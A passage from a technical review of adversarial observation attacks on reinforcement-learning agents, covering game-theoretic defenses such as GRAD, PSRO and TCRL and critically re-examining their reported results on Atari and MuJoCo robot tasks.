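There are now twice as many steps, so the discount per half-step becomes $\sqrt{\gamma}$. The reward arrives on the second half-step, and dividing it by $\sqrt{\gamma}$ keeps the total return the same:

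$$(\sqrt{\gamma})^{2t+1} \cdot \frac{R}{\sqrt{\gamma}} = \gamma^t R.$$

Every strategy in the original game corresponds to a strategy in the converted game with the same return, so an equilibrium of one game is an equilibrium of the other.

The solver works with *beliefs*, which assign a probability to each possible true state. For each belief it reaches, it keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of the game, and it explores further wherever the bounds are too far apart. When the bounds for the starting belief are within $\epsilon$ of each other, it returns a strategy for each player. (This $\epsilon$ is a numerical tolerance, not the per-step bound.) Neither player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by switching to another strategy, which is what "epsilon-Nash" in the title means.

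### A two-step game in which memory helps the attacker

The paper tests the solver on a game small enough to solve by hand. The version here merges two safe actions into one, which leaves its values unchanged.

The agent first picks a route. Route A leads to state 2 or 3, and route B leads to state 1 or 2, with equal probability. The agent then receives one reading of the state and either bets or plays safe. A bet earns 2 in state 2 and loses 2 in the other states. Playing safe loses 1 in state 2 and earns nothing in the others. The attacker may show state 1 as 1 or 2, state 2 as 2 or 3, and state 3 as 3 or 1. Without an attack, the agent bets only in state 2 and earns 1 on average.

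An attacker with memory knows which route the agent took. On route A it always shows 3, and on route B it always shows 2. The reading then gives the agent no information, so the agent earns 0 on average if it bets and −0.5 if it plays safe. The agent can guarantee an average of 0 against any attacker by ignoring the reading and betting every time, so the value of the game is 0.

A memoryless attacker can't do this. State 2 occurs on both routes, and the attacker would have to show it as 3 on one and as 2 on the other without knowing which route the agent is on. Its best compromise is to show state 2 as each of them half of the time, state 1 always as 2, and state 3 always as 3. On route A, the agent now sees a 2 in a quarter of the games. It must then be in state 2, so it bets and wins 2. Otherwise it sees a 3, which means state 3 with probability 2/3, and playing safe costs it 1/3 on average:

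$$\tfrac14 \times 2 - \tfrac34 \times \tfrac13 = 0.25.$$

Route B gives the same result. The paper reports 0.25 as the value when both players are memoryless and 0 when both remember.

The figure of 0.25 comes with a condition, which is that the attacker commits to its rule first and the agent then chooses its best response. A memoryless agent that has to commit first does worse. Suppose it takes route A, bets when it sees a 2, and plays safe when it sees a 3. The attacker can then show state 2 as 3 every time, and the agent earns −0.5 on average. In fact, no memoryless policy in this game guarantees more than 0. If the agent bets on a 3 with probability $b$, an attacker who shows 3 throughout route A holds it to

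$$\tfrac12(3b - 1) + \tfrac12(-2b) = \tfrac{b-1}{2} \le 0,$$

and the same holds for route B with a reading of 2. The attacker doesn't have to know the route, because it can always show state 2 as whichever of the two readings the agent handles worse.

An agent with memory can do better against a memoryless attacker. It tosses a coin to choose its route and remembers the result. On route A it bets only when it sees a 2, and on route B only when it sees a 3. No matter how the attacker shows state 2, the agent wins 2 on one route and loses 1 on the other, so it earns 0.5 on average in that state. It is in state 2 half of the time and always plays safe in the other states, so its overall average is 0.25.

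| Return that the agent can guarantee | Attacker without memory | Attacker with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without memory | 0 | 0 |
| Agent with memory | 0.25 | 0 |

The top row agrees with the proof that memory doesn't help an attacker facing a memoryless agent. The attacker does benefit from memory when the agent also has it, as shown by the drop from 0.25 to 0 in the bottom row.

### Atari Freeway, where memory helps the agent

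The same paper solved a short stretch of Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The agent makes 12 decisions and repeats each action for 30 frames. With the game's default start, the agent could play a fixed sequence of actions without looking at the screen, which made observation attacks useless. The researchers therefore looked for two starting screens similar enough for the attacker to make one look like the other, and made them equally likely.

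| Game | No attack | Both players memoryless | Both players with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step game | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.857 | 0.759 | 0.817 |

In Freeway, the attack reduces the agent's performance by 0.098 when neither the attacker nor the agent has memory, and by 0.040 when both do. The paper attributes the difference to the agent's improved ability to detect manipulation, but notes that in theory giving both memory could either increase or reduce the attack's effect.

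Giving one player memory can't reduce what that player can guarantee, because it can always ignore the memory. When both players get memory, the result depends on which one learns more from it. In the two-step game, the agent sees only one informative reading, so memory adds only its own route, while the attacker learns the one fact it was missing. In Freeway, the agent doesn't know which of the two starts it got. Earlier readings and actions may help it tell them apart, or at least choose actions that work for both. The attacker sees the true state throughout, so memory probably adds less for it.

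The Freeway result is weaker evidence than the calculation for the two-step game. The solver placed the value with memory between 0.8166 and 0.8169, but the paper calls the memoryless value approximate, and the apparent benefit of memory depends on that value. The researchers also chose starting screens that were easy to confuse. They report results only for giving memory to both players or to neither, so the results don't show how much each player gained from it.

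### How far exact solutions can go

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the game, and so does the solver's running time. The paper measured running times on random games with four actions, using one core of a laptop processor. The times for up to eight steps are averages over five games.

| Steps | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 743 | 0.08 seconds |
| 6 | 12,263 | 1.5 seconds |
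| 8 | 196,583 | 52 seconds |
| 10 | 3.1 million | 37 minutes |

According to the paper, every two extra steps multiply the running time by 20 to 30, though the last two increases in the table are somewhat steeper. At a factor of 30, a 12-step game would take about 18 hours, a 14-step game 23 days and a 20-step game some 1,700 years. Computer memory is also a limit, since the 10-step game already needed 8.6 gigabytes. Ten steps cover a tenth of a second for a balancing robot that reads its sensors a hundred times a second.

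Freeway took only two seconds despite its 12 decisions, because many of its histories lead to equivalent situations and the researchers could merge them. The method can therefore handle some long games, if they have few distinct situations. But it also needs finite lists of states, readings and actions. Hopper has continuous readings and episodes of up to a thousand steps, so the solver can't determine how close the LSTM agents are to the best possible defense. The paper suggests replacing the exact solver with neural networks trained by self-play, which would scale further but give up the guarantee.

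*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also treats defense as a game with hidden information, and it covers attacks on states, actions and rewards as well as observations. It uses a Stackelberg game, in which the agent commits to a strategy first and the attacker responds to it, as when a company sells a robot whose policy attackers can study. In the two-step game, a memoryless agent can guarantee only 0 when it commits first.

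*Advantage-based Temporal Attack* tested this defense on Pong. The defended agents scored between 18 and 19.5 without an attack, but between −7 and −10 under the strongest attack on each. Under attack, they did slightly better than agents with adversarial training and no better than agents with the smoothness penalty, which scored between −3 and −10. An exact solution of the game between attacker and agent would guarantee the best worst-case return of any defense. But a full game of Pong is far too long to solve exactly, so these agents presumably learned an approximate solution, and their scores are weak evidence of how well the exact one would do.

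## Training methods built for coupled attacks

Exact solvers can't handle a robot with continuous readings and long episodes, so Liang and colleagues look for an approximate equilibrium. Their method, GRAD (Game-theoretic Response approach for Adversarial Defense), trains a growing population of agents against a growing population of coupled attackers. It builds on a 2003 algorithm for games too large to write out in full.

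### The double oracle method

McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, studied how to plan a robot's route past hidden cameras. A complete payoff table for this game would need a row for every route and a column for every camera placement. Their double oracle method builds only part of the table. It needs an *oracle* for each player, any procedure that finds the player's best response to a given opponent strategy.

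A small invented game shows how it works. An attacker can make a robot's tilt sensor read too far left, read too far right, or swing slowly between the two. The robot can use a policy that compensates for a left error, one that compensates for a right error, or a cautious one that moves slowly whatever it sees. The table gives the robot's return.

| Robot's policy | Left error | Right error | Swinging error |
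|---|---|---|---|
| Allows for a left error | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| Allows for a right error | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Cautious | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose the method starts with the policy that allows for a left error and an attacker that uses a left error.

1. With one strategy each, the robot's return is 9. The robot has no better response to a left error. The attacker does better with a right error, which cuts the return to 1, so the method adds the right error to the game.
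2. The attacker now prefers the right error. The robot's best response is to allow for it, which earns 9, so the method adds that policy.
3. In the game with two strategies each, both players choose between their strategies with equal probability, and the robot earns 5 on average. The cautious policy would earn only 4 against the attacker's mixture, and the swinging error would leave the robot 6 against its own. Neither player can gain by adding a strategy, so the method stops.

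The result is an equilibrium of the whole game, even though the cautious policy and the swinging error were never added to the smaller game. Each round also gives an upper and a lower bound on the value of the game. The robot can't guarantee more than its best response earns against the current attacker mixture, and it can guarantee at least what its own mixture earns against the attacker's best response. The upper bound is 9 and the lower bound is 1 in each of the first two rounds, and both are 5 in the third. In practice, the method can stop once the bounds are close enough.

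On a map with 328 possible camera placements, McMahan and colleagues' method took 47 rounds and 8.4 seconds, while solving the full game directly took 104 seconds. They proved that the method always reaches an equilibrium when both players have finitely many strategies, because in the worst case it adds every strategy and solves the full game.

### From a payoff table to trained policies

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to games in which each strategy is a neural network. Their method, Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), uses reinforcement learning as the oracle. This works because a player facing opponents with fixed policies has an ordinary decision problem, though possibly one with hidden information. PSRO estimates each entry of the payoff table by having two policies play each other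 repeatedly.

PSRO also lets the designer choose which mixture of opponents a new policy trains against. Putting all the weight on the latest opponent gives iterated best response. Weighting all opponents equally gives fictitious play, and using the Nash equilibrium of the current payoff table gives the double oracle method.

Lanctot and colleagues warn that a policy trained only against equilibrium opponents may do badly in situations those opponents never create. They therefore give every policy in the mixture at least a small probability. They also note that the double oracle method sometimes has to add every strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the only equilibrium uses all three moves.

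### GRAD's training loop

GRAD is PSRO with an agent on one side and, on the other, an attacker that obeys both the per-step bound $\epsilon$ and the coupling limit $\bar\epsilon$. It starts with a few policies for each player, fills in their payoff table, and computes an equilibrium mixture for each side. Each round then has six steps:

1. The program draws an attacker from the current attacker mixture and freezes it. A new agent plays against it, seeing only the false observations, and learns from the rewards. The program repeats this with further draws from the mixture.
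2. The new agent joins the agent population.
3. The program draws agents from the agent mixture and trains a new attacker against them, with the negative of the agent's reward as the attacker's reward. For attacks on observations, the attacker is a version of PA-AD that searches only among perturbations allowed by both limits.
4. The new attacker joins the attacker population.
5. The new policies play against the other side's population, and their average returns fill in the missing entries of the payoff table.
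6. The program computes an equilibrium of the larger table, which gives the mixtures for the next round.

The new attacker in step 3 trains against the mixture from the previous round, which doesn't yet include the new agent. Later attackers train against that agent only if it has nonzero probability in the new equilibrium.

Both players learn with PPO. Over the first half of training, $\epsilon$ and $\bar\epsilon$ rise gradually from zero to their full values. This gives the agent time to learn the task before it faces strong attacks, but the early attackers learn under tighter limits than those used in testing. The mixture can drop these early attackers once stronger ones have joined. Liang and colleagues report that final performance differed by no more than 5% between coupling limits of $\epsilon/5$ and $\epsilon/10$.

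### Deploying a mixture

GRAD returns a mixture of policies. A robot using it would draw one policy at random at the start of each episode and follow it to the end. In the tilt game, this guarantees an average return of 5, while the best single policy, the cautious one, guarantees 4.

Alternating training, as in ATLA, returns one agent, trained most recently against one attacker. In the tilt game, this training would cycle. The agent learns to allow for a left error, the attacker switches to a right error, the agent adapts, and the attacker switches back. Whenever training stops, a new attacker can hold the final agent to a return of 1. GRAD avoids this by keeping earlier attackers in the population, so an agent that forgets how to handle one of them scores badly in the payoff table.

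A neural network may retain more than this example suggests, since ATLA keeps updating the same agent. But *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes a related weakness. The attacker learns from the behavior of a fixed agent, which then changes, so the attacker is always fitted to an outdated version of the agent. The paper proposes a different form of alternating training rather than a search for an equilibrium.

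The benefit of a mixture depends on the attacker not knowing which policy is in use. If a manufacturer drew one policy from the mixture and permanently installed it in a robot, an attacker could study that robot and hold it to a return of 1. Liang and colleagues trained their test attackers from scratch against the finished agents, but they don't specify whether an attacker faced the whole mixture or one policy drawn from it.

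An attacker with a recurrent network might still work out which policy in a mixture it faces by watching how the robot moves during an episode. A coupling limit would slow the attacker's response.

GRAD differs from standard PA-ATLA in both its training loop and its use of coupled attackers. To separate the effects of these two differences, Liang and colleagues also trained a version of PA-ATLA against a coupled attacker.

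### The convergence proof

Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium under certain conditions. The proof uses *exploitability*, which measures how far a pair of mixtures is from an equilibrium. With $\sigma_a$ for the agent's mixture, $\sigma_v$ for the attacker's, and $J$ for the agent's expected return, it is

$$e(\sigma_a, \sigma_v) = \max_{\pi} J(\pi, \sigma_v) - \min_{\nu} J(\sigma_a, \nu).$$

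In the tilt game, exploitability is 9 − 1 = 8 in the first two rounds and 5 − 5 = 0 in the third. GRAD can't compute the exact maximum and minimum, so it estimates exploitability from the returns of the newly trained policies. This estimate is $\hat e$, and $\delta$ is the error the designer will accept.

1. Assume that each newly trained policy comes within $\delta/4$ of the return of a true best response. The two shortfalls together are at most $\delta/2$, so $e \le \hat e + \delta/2$.
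2. The program stops when $\hat e$ is below $\delta/2$. Exploitability is then below $\delta$, and neither player can gain more than $\delta$ by switching strategy.
3. If the program doesn't stop, at least one of the two new policies must be missing from its population. A policy that is already there can't do better than the current equilibrium, so if both were already there, $\hat e$ would be zero or less and the program would have stopped.
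4. With a finite horizon and a fixed list of actions, there are only finitely many deterministic policies to add. The program must therefore stop eventually, at the latest when it has added them all.

The last step requires assumptions that the proposition doesn't state. A policy that uses memory assigns an action to every possible history of observations, so there are finitely many policies only if there are finitely many possible observations. The attacker must also choose from a finite set of perturbations.

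Even then, a problem with ten steps, two possible readings and two actions has 2,046 possible histories and $2^{2046}$ deterministic policies, a number with 616 digits. The proof therefore gives no useful limit on training time, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PSRO can take exponentially long in the worst case.

The GRAD experiments use simulated robots with continuous torques and readings. This makes the number of policies infinite, so the proof doesn't cover these experiments. GRAD may still find a good approximation in these tasks, but only testing the agents can provide evidence of that.

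### When the training misses the best response

The assumption in the first step would be a problem even in a finite game, because deep reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a trained policy is close to the best response. Suppose the attacker's training goes badly in the first round of the tilt game and finds only the left error again. The estimated exploitability is then 9 − 9 = 0, the same as at convergence, so the program stops with an agent that appears to guarantee 9 but has a true worst-case return of 1.

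*Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its version of PSRO. One of its two oracles is exact, but the other uses deep reinforcement learning, so the paper calls its result an "empirical equilibrium". Training stops when new policies no longer improve the game's value by more than a set threshold. This shows only that the learning algorithm has stopped finding such improvements, whereas the exact solver in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* bounds its error.

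A limited training budget makes the assumption harder to satisfy. *DiffFP* (2025) notes that methods of this kind have to stop training each best response early, which fills the population with under-trained policies. If GRAD divided 10 million steps equally among ten rounds, each new agent would get at most 1 million, whereas Andam and colleagues gave every agent in their comparison of defenses 2 million.

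### Costs and later equilibrium methods

Liang and colleagues trained GRAD for 10 million steps on Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, which took about 20 hours on a single V100 GPU. Ant and Humanoid needed 20 million steps and about 40 hours. Because training took so long, they initially chose GRAD's settings on a simpler task, an inverted pendulum. The ATLA agents they compared it with were trained for 2 million or 10 million steps, depending on task difficulty. GRAD's longer training might explain some of any advantage it has over them.

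Testing can also require a lot of computation. Andam and colleagues report that training the PA-AD attackers to test one defense on one task took about 935 CPU-hours, or 39 days on a single processor core. Including two other kinds of attack raised the total to 1,382 CPU-hours. A thorough test requires this computation even if the defense took little to train.

PSRO also has to run episodes to fill in its payoff table, and it needs more of them as the populations grow. With ten policies on each side, adding one for each player creates 21 new entries. At 50 episodes per entry and 1,000 steps per episode, filling them in takes more than a million steps. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Simulation-Free PSRO* that this kind of simulation is the main bottleneck in PSRO's running time. Their version avoids it and limits the number of strategies it keeps, removing old ones as new ones arrive.

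Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, try to reduce the number of rounds instead. Ordinary PSRO adds a best response to the current mixture, even if that policy barely improves how well the population represents the full game. Global PSRO trains several candidates and selects among them by how much they would reduce the whole population's exploitability. It reached lower exploitability in far fewer rounds than earlier versions of PSRO. Either method could in principle replace the PSRO loop in GRAD, since Liang and colleagues say their approach doesn't depend on that particular algorithm.

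*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) also uses an equilibrium method, double oracle, to find mixed strategies for an attacker who feeds false data to a routing system and a defender who tries to detect it. GRAD, by contrast, makes the agent cope with false data.

### TCRL, a defense without an attacker

Xu and colleagues' method for constrained reinforcement learning, TCRL, avoids the computation needed to train attackers. It learns an estimate of the worst-case safety cost, much as WocaR learns a pessimistic value for rewards, and adds two constraints on how the rewards vary over time. Training adjusts the penalty for each constraint according to how badly the agent violates it. Xu and colleagues ran their experiments on an ordinary desktop processor.

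Write $c$ for the safety cost of a step. The worst-case estimate should satisfy

$$\underline{Q}_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Bigl[ c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a' \in \Omega(s')} \underline{Q}_c(s',a') \Bigr],$$

where $\Omega(s)$ is WocaR's set of actions that an attacker can trigger:

$$\Omega(s) = \{\pi(\tilde s) : \lVert \tilde s - s \rVert \le \epsilon\}.$$

#### The missing coupling limit

The equation doesn't include the coupling limit, although Xu and colleagues describe it as the worst case under coupled attacks. $\Omega(s)$ contains every action that an error of up to $\epsilon$ could trigger, regardless of the previous error, so the equation would be the same for an independent attacker.

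An agent trained on this equation would still be protected against coupled attacks, but it would be as cautious as one trained for independent attacks. With the tall load, for example, it would have a reason to choose the slow policy even when the coupling limit made the fast one safe.

To include the coupling, the estimate would also have to depend on the previous perturbation $q$ and the current coupling limit:

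$$\Omega(s, q, \bar\epsilon_t) = \{\pi(s+p) : \lVert p \rVert \le \epsilon,\ \lVert p - q \rVert \le \bar\epsilon_t\}.$$

The coupling limit appears in an appendix, in a formula for finding harmful observations. There it is the radius of a ball around the true state, so it limits the size of the error, not how fast the error changes.

#### A minimum in place of a maximum

The formula for training the network has a different problem. Its target for the estimate is

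$$c_t + \gamma \min_{a' \in \Omega(s_{t+1})} \underline{Q}_c(s_{t+1}, a'),$$

with a minimum where the equation above has a maximum. Suppose that an attacker could trigger either of two actions in the next state, one with a future safety cost of 0 and one with a future cost of 50. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and with no immediate cost, the maximum gives a target of 49.5 and the minimum gives 0. A network trained on the minimum would learn that the state is safe, on the assumption that the attacker picks the action that does the least harm.

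The appendix proof also uses a minimum, and writes a reward where the cost should be. It shows that repeated updates converge to a single answer, which is true for both a minimum and a maximum, so it doesn't reveal the mismatch. The appendix also calls the result of enlarging $\Omega$ a lower bound on the worst-case cost, but it should be an upper bound, because enlarging the set can only raise a maximum.

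All of these details would be correct for WocaR, which deals with rewards, where the worst case is a minimum. Xu and colleagues most likely adapted WocaR's formulas and changed only some of them. The short version of their paper, published at the AAMAS conference in 2026, contains the same mismatch.

The formulas alone don't show which version the experiments used. Removing the cost constraint raised the safety cost in all four tasks, but that could happen with either version. The constraint takes a maximum over the actions an attacker could trigger in the current state, so even a network trained on the minimum would account for an attack at the current step. However, it would underestimate the harm from later attacks.

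### Correlated rewards and correlated perturbations

TCRL's other two constraints apply to the sequence of rewards. Xu and colleagues argue that a coupled attacker uses past rewards to learn the agent's reward function, so making the rewards harder to predict should disrupt the attack.

The correlation constraint limits

$$C_{\text{corr}} = \frac{1}{w^2} \sum_{k=1}^{w} \sum_{l=1}^{k} \bigl| \phi(r_t, r_{t-l}) \bigr|,$$

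where $\phi$ is the correlation between the current reward and the reward $l$ steps earlier, and $w$ is the length of the window. The correlation with the previous reward appears $w$ times in the sum and the correlation with the oldest reward only once, so recent rewards count most.

The entropy constraint limits how much the entropy of the rewards in the window may change from one step to the next. The rewards are sorted into bins, and their entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of rewards in bin $i$. Entropy is zero when all the rewards fall into one bin and highest when they spread evenly over all the bins. If a window holds 100 rewards in the same bin, moving one of them to another bin raises the entropy from 0 to 0.056.

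But correlated rewards don't imply correlated perturbations. Take the cart that follows a painted line, and let it correct a fraction $k$ of its apparent distance at each step, with a reward that depends on its true distance:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-k)\,x_t - k\,p_t.$$

Even when the sensor errors are independent, successive positions have a correlation of $1-k$. At $k = 0.1$, this correlation is 0.9 and comes entirely from the cart's slow response.

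| Fraction corrected per step | Correlation between successive positions (random errors) | Distance from the line under a constant error of 0.1 m | Distance under an alternating error of 0.1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 m | 0.005 m |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 m | 0.1 m |

An agent could satisfy the correlation constraint by correcting the whole distance at once, but a constant error would push it just as far off the line as before, and an alternating error would push it 19 times as far. Once the cart has settled under a constant error, its reward no longer changes, so the entropy stays at zero and the correlation is undefined. Neither constraint would then detect the constant error, which is the most persistent attack possible.

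It is also unclear which rewards the constraints apply to. Xu and colleagues define both constraints on rewards received under attack, but their published algorithm collects its data by running the policy in the task and includes no step that attacks it.

Removing the two reward constraints lowered the agents' rewards under attack in all four tasks, but the experiments don't support the explanation based on prediction. The coupled attacker in the tests doesn't learn from past rewards. It uses the agent's own estimates of future reward and safety cost, and chooses the action with the worst combination of the two from those it can trigger. The constraints may therefore help for some other reason, such as by making training more stable.

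## How defenses trained on independent attacks fare against coupled ones

Two groups, which built GRAD and TCRL, have tested older defenses against coupled attacks. Both report that the defenses do worse, but the size of the drop varies widely between tasks, and neither test isolates the effect of coupling.

### GRAD's tests on simulated robots

Liang and colleagues used five tasks from the MuJoCo physics simulator: Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. Hopper's observation has 11 numbers, and Humanoid's, the largest, has 376. For each method, they trained ten agents from different random seeds and kept the one with median robustness. They then trained new PA-AD attackers against that agent, with and without the coupling limit, and averaged the agent's return over 100 episodes. The per-step bound ranged from 0.05 on Walker to 0.15 on HalfCheetah and Ant, and the coupling limit was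 usually a fifth of that bound.

The GRAD paper compared GRAD with WocaR, ordinary PA-ATLA, and a version of PA-ATLA trained against a coupled attacker ("coupled PA-ATLA" below). Without an attack, the four agents' returns were within about 7% of each other on every task. An earlier 2023 version of the paper gives exact returns.

| Agent | Attack | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
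|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR | None | 3588 | 4102 | 6032 | 5576 | 5781 |
| WocaR | Independent | 2570 | 2715 | 4225 | 3145 | 2236 |
| WocaR | Coupled | 2298 | 2562 | 4136 | 3046 | 1974 |
| GRAD | None | 3345 | 4089 | 6149 | 5376 | 5772 |
| GRAD | Independent | 2899 | 3108 | 4447 | 3397 | 2787 |
| GRAD | Coupled | 2867 | 2945 | 4526 | 3519 | 2864 |
| PA-ATLA | Independent | 2532 | 2241 | 3849 | 2874 | 1435 |
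| Coupled PA-ATLA | Coupled | 2286 | 2095 | 3572 | 2594 | 1462 |

WocaR's return was lower under the coupled attack than under the independent one on all five tasks, by 2% (HalfCheetah) to 12% (Humanoid). These drops are small compared with the damage the independent attack did. On Humanoid, the independent attack removed 61% of WocaR's return, and the coupled attack removed 66%. GRAD's return changed by at most 5% between the two attacks, and on three tasks it was higher under the coupled one.

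The table gives results for each version of PA-ATLA only against the kind of attack it trained on, so it doesn't show how much worse ordinary PA-ATLA performs when the attack is coupled.

Liang and colleagues also report that the WocaR and GRAD Humanoid agents both kept their balance reasonably well under independent attacks. But the WocaR agent tended to fall to one side under coupled attacks, as one would expect if the attacker kept pushing it in the same direction.

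### Where the 45% figure comes from

The final paper reports that GRAD's average performance under coupled observation attacks is 45% higher than that of the strongest baseline. The earlier version reports a lead of "up to 45%", and its returns support only this weaker claim. In that version, WocaR is the strongest baseline on every task, though only narrowly on Hopper. GRAD's lead over WocaR is 25% on Hopper, 15% on Walker, 9% on HalfCheetah, 16% on Ant and 45% on Humanoid, an average of 22%.

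GRAD's average lead over coupled PA-ATLA, however, is almost exactly 45%. The final paper may report the average lead over the wrong baseline, or the Humanoid result without the words "up to". Or Liang and colleagues may have run new experiments in which GRAD did much better. But the final paper also gives exact returns for a related attack, and GRAD's average lead there is only 19%.

That attack applies the coupling limit to the mean of the last ten perturbations. The lead in the bottom row is measured against the baseline that did better on the task.

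| Agent | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | 2334 | 2137 | 3669 | 2689 | 1573 |
| WocaR | 2256 | 2619 | 4228 | 3229 | 2017 |
| GRAD | 2869 | 3134 | 4439 | 3617 | 2736 |
| GRAD's lead | 23% | 20% | 5% | 12% | 36% |

The smallest lead, on HalfCheetah, is 211 points, and each of the two returns has a spread of about 285. If the spread is the standard deviation over 100 episodes, as in the paper's graphs, chance differences between episodes are unlikely to explain the lead. But the spread doesn't reflect differences between training runs, which can be large in reinforcement learning.

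The description of the ten-step rule is ambiguous. On one reading, the rule excludes nothing at the usual setting, which would make this an ordinary independent attack. WocaR's returns under this attack don't show which reading is correct, since they are closer to its returns under the independent attack on HalfCheetah and Ant, but closer to those under the coupled attack on Hopper and Humanoid.

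### Attacks on actions and changes to the physics

GRAD also did well when the attacker changed the agent's actions. On Humanoid, Liang and colleagues report a lead of 17% under independent action attacks and 40% under coupled ones. The earlier version includes an agent that used AR-PPO, a method for coping with noisy actions. Its return was 6% to 48% lower under coupled action attacks than under independent ones, a much larger drop than WocaR's under observation attacks. However, its return was already low under independent attacks, at 1117 on Humanoid compared with 5379 without an attack.

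When a coupled attacker could distort both observations and actions at every step, GRAD's lead was at least 10% and reached 30% on several tasks. GRAD was also ahead when random noise, which it had not experienced in training, replaced up to 20% of the agent's actions. In a test without an attacker, Liang and colleagues changed the stiffness of a joint on Hopper and Walker and the range of HalfCheetah's back actuator. GRAD's returns were 14% higher on Hopper, 2% higher on Walker and 20% higher on HalfCheetah than those of the better of two agents trained with robust natural actor-critic, a method for coping with inaccurate simulators. But on HalfCheetah, GRAD kept only 23% of its normal return, about the same as the other agent's 21%.

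These tests suggest that GRAD is robust to many kinds of disturbance, but they don't show whether training on coupled attacks made it so.

### Why a tighter limit made the attack stronger

WocaR had a higher return under the independent attack than under the coupled one on all five tasks, even though the best independent attack must be at least as harmful as the best coupled one.

The experiment with different coupling limits shows the same pattern. The attack on WocaR was most harmful at $\bar\epsilon = 0.02$, a fifth of the per-step bound on Humanoid, and weaker at looser limits. The earlier version of the paper has similar experiments on Ant and Humanoid, with coupling limits up to 0.1. These limits are below $2\epsilon$ (0.3 on Ant and 0.2 on Humanoid), the point at which the coupling limit no longer restricts the attack.

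WocaR's returns on Hopper under the two attacks differ by 272 points, with standard errors of 23 and 13, so chance variation between episodes can't explain the difference. The choice of the median agent can't explain it either, even if a different agent was the median under each attack. If all ten agents do at least as well under their worst coupled attack as under their worst independent one, the median return must also be at least as high under the coupled attacks.

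The remaining explanation is that the independent attackers failed to find stronger attacks that were available to them. This failure explains the whole measured drop of 2% to 12%, except for any part due to chance.

The coupling limit may help the attacker explore, besides leaving it fewer perturbations to search. An untrained attacker tries perturbations roughly at random. If it can choose a new one freely at every step, most of them cancel out and the robot rarely falls. With a coupling limit, a random perturbation in one direction lasts for several steps, so the attacker may cause a fall early in training and learn from it. Nobody has tested this explanation on these tasks.

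An older learned attack did far more damage than PA-AD to the PA-ATLA agent that Sun and colleagues tested on Hopper, which was already evidence that PA-AD can miss strong attacks. That agent kept a return of 2521 under PA-AD, close to the 2532 that the GRAD study's PA-ATLA agent kept under an independent attack. The earlier version of the GRAD study describes its results as the lowest returns under six kinds of attack, but its appendix says they are returns under PA-AD, which it calls the strongest. If the two agents are similar, the older attack would have done far more damage to the GRAD study's agent than PA-AD did, with or without a coupling limit.

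The per-step bound permits both attacks, so the lower of an agent's two returns is a fairer estimate of its robustness to independent attacks. The table shows how using the lower return changes GRAD's lead over WocaR.

| Returns compared | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under the independent attack | 13% | 14% | 5% | 8% | 25% | 13% |
| Under the coupled attack | 25% | 15% | 9% | 16% | 45% | 22% |
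| Lower of the two | 25% | 15% | 8% | 12% | 41% | 20% |

Most of GRAD's extra lead over WocaR under the coupled attack remains in the bottom row, which measures robustness to attacks under the ordinary per-step bound. The coupled attack therefore exposed an existing weakness of WocaR to independent attacks that didn't show up in the standard test. This doesn't show that the per-step bound is the wrong threat model.

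It is reasonable to consider how easy an attack is to find, since real attackers also have limited time to search. But the result would then depend on how well PA-AD searches with a given amount of training, and a better search method for independent attacks could remove or reverse the difference.

### What explains GRAD's lead

GRAD differs from WocaR and ordinary PA-ATLA in at least three ways that could explain its lead. It trained against coupled attackers, it used a population of policies, and it probably trained for longer.

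Coupled PA-ATLA trained against the same kind of attacker as GRAD, but GRAD's return under coupled attacks was still 25% higher on Hopper and 96% higher on Humanoid, with the other tasks in between. WocaR also did better than coupled PA-ATLA on every task, although it didn't train against an attacker at all. The kind of attacker GRAD trained against therefore doesn't fully explain its results.

Coupled training may not have made PA-ATLA much more robust either. Ordinary PA-ATLA's returns under the ten-step attack were 2% to 8% higher than coupled PA-ATLA's under the basic coupled attack. This comparison is rough because the attacks differ, and the ten-step attack seems slightly weaker against WocaR on four of the five tasks.

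GRAD did better than the baselines against both coupled and independent attacks, which suggests that its training made it more robust in general, not just to coupled attacks. An agent that specialised in coupled attacks might do worse against independent ones, where the error can suddenly reverse.

Longer training could have this effect, and on Ant and Humanoid, GRAD had at least twice as many training steps as the ATLA agents. But step counts are hard to compare between these methods, because GRAD divides its training among many policies, while ATLA keeps improving the same one. Liang and colleagues also tuned GRAD's training settings, starting from ones that worked for ATLA and for PPO, the learning algorithm these methods all use.

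Using a population is another plausible explanation, since training against many attackers makes an agent less likely to overfit to one of them, and a mixture of policies may be harder to attack than a single policy.

Two more experiments would help separate these explanations. Training coupled PA-ATLA for as many steps as GRAD would show how much of GRAD's lead comes from longer training. Training GRAD against independent attackers and testing it under both kinds of attack would show what the coupling contributes, since all the GRAD agents in the paper trained against coupled attackers.

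### TCRL's tests on safety costs

Xu and colleagues measured both reward and safety cost in simulated tasks where the agent controls a ball or a car. In the Circle tasks, the agent has to drive around a hazard zone without entering it. In the Run tasks, it earns reward for speed but incurs a safety cost if it crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed limit. Each result is an average over 50 episodes and ten random seeds.

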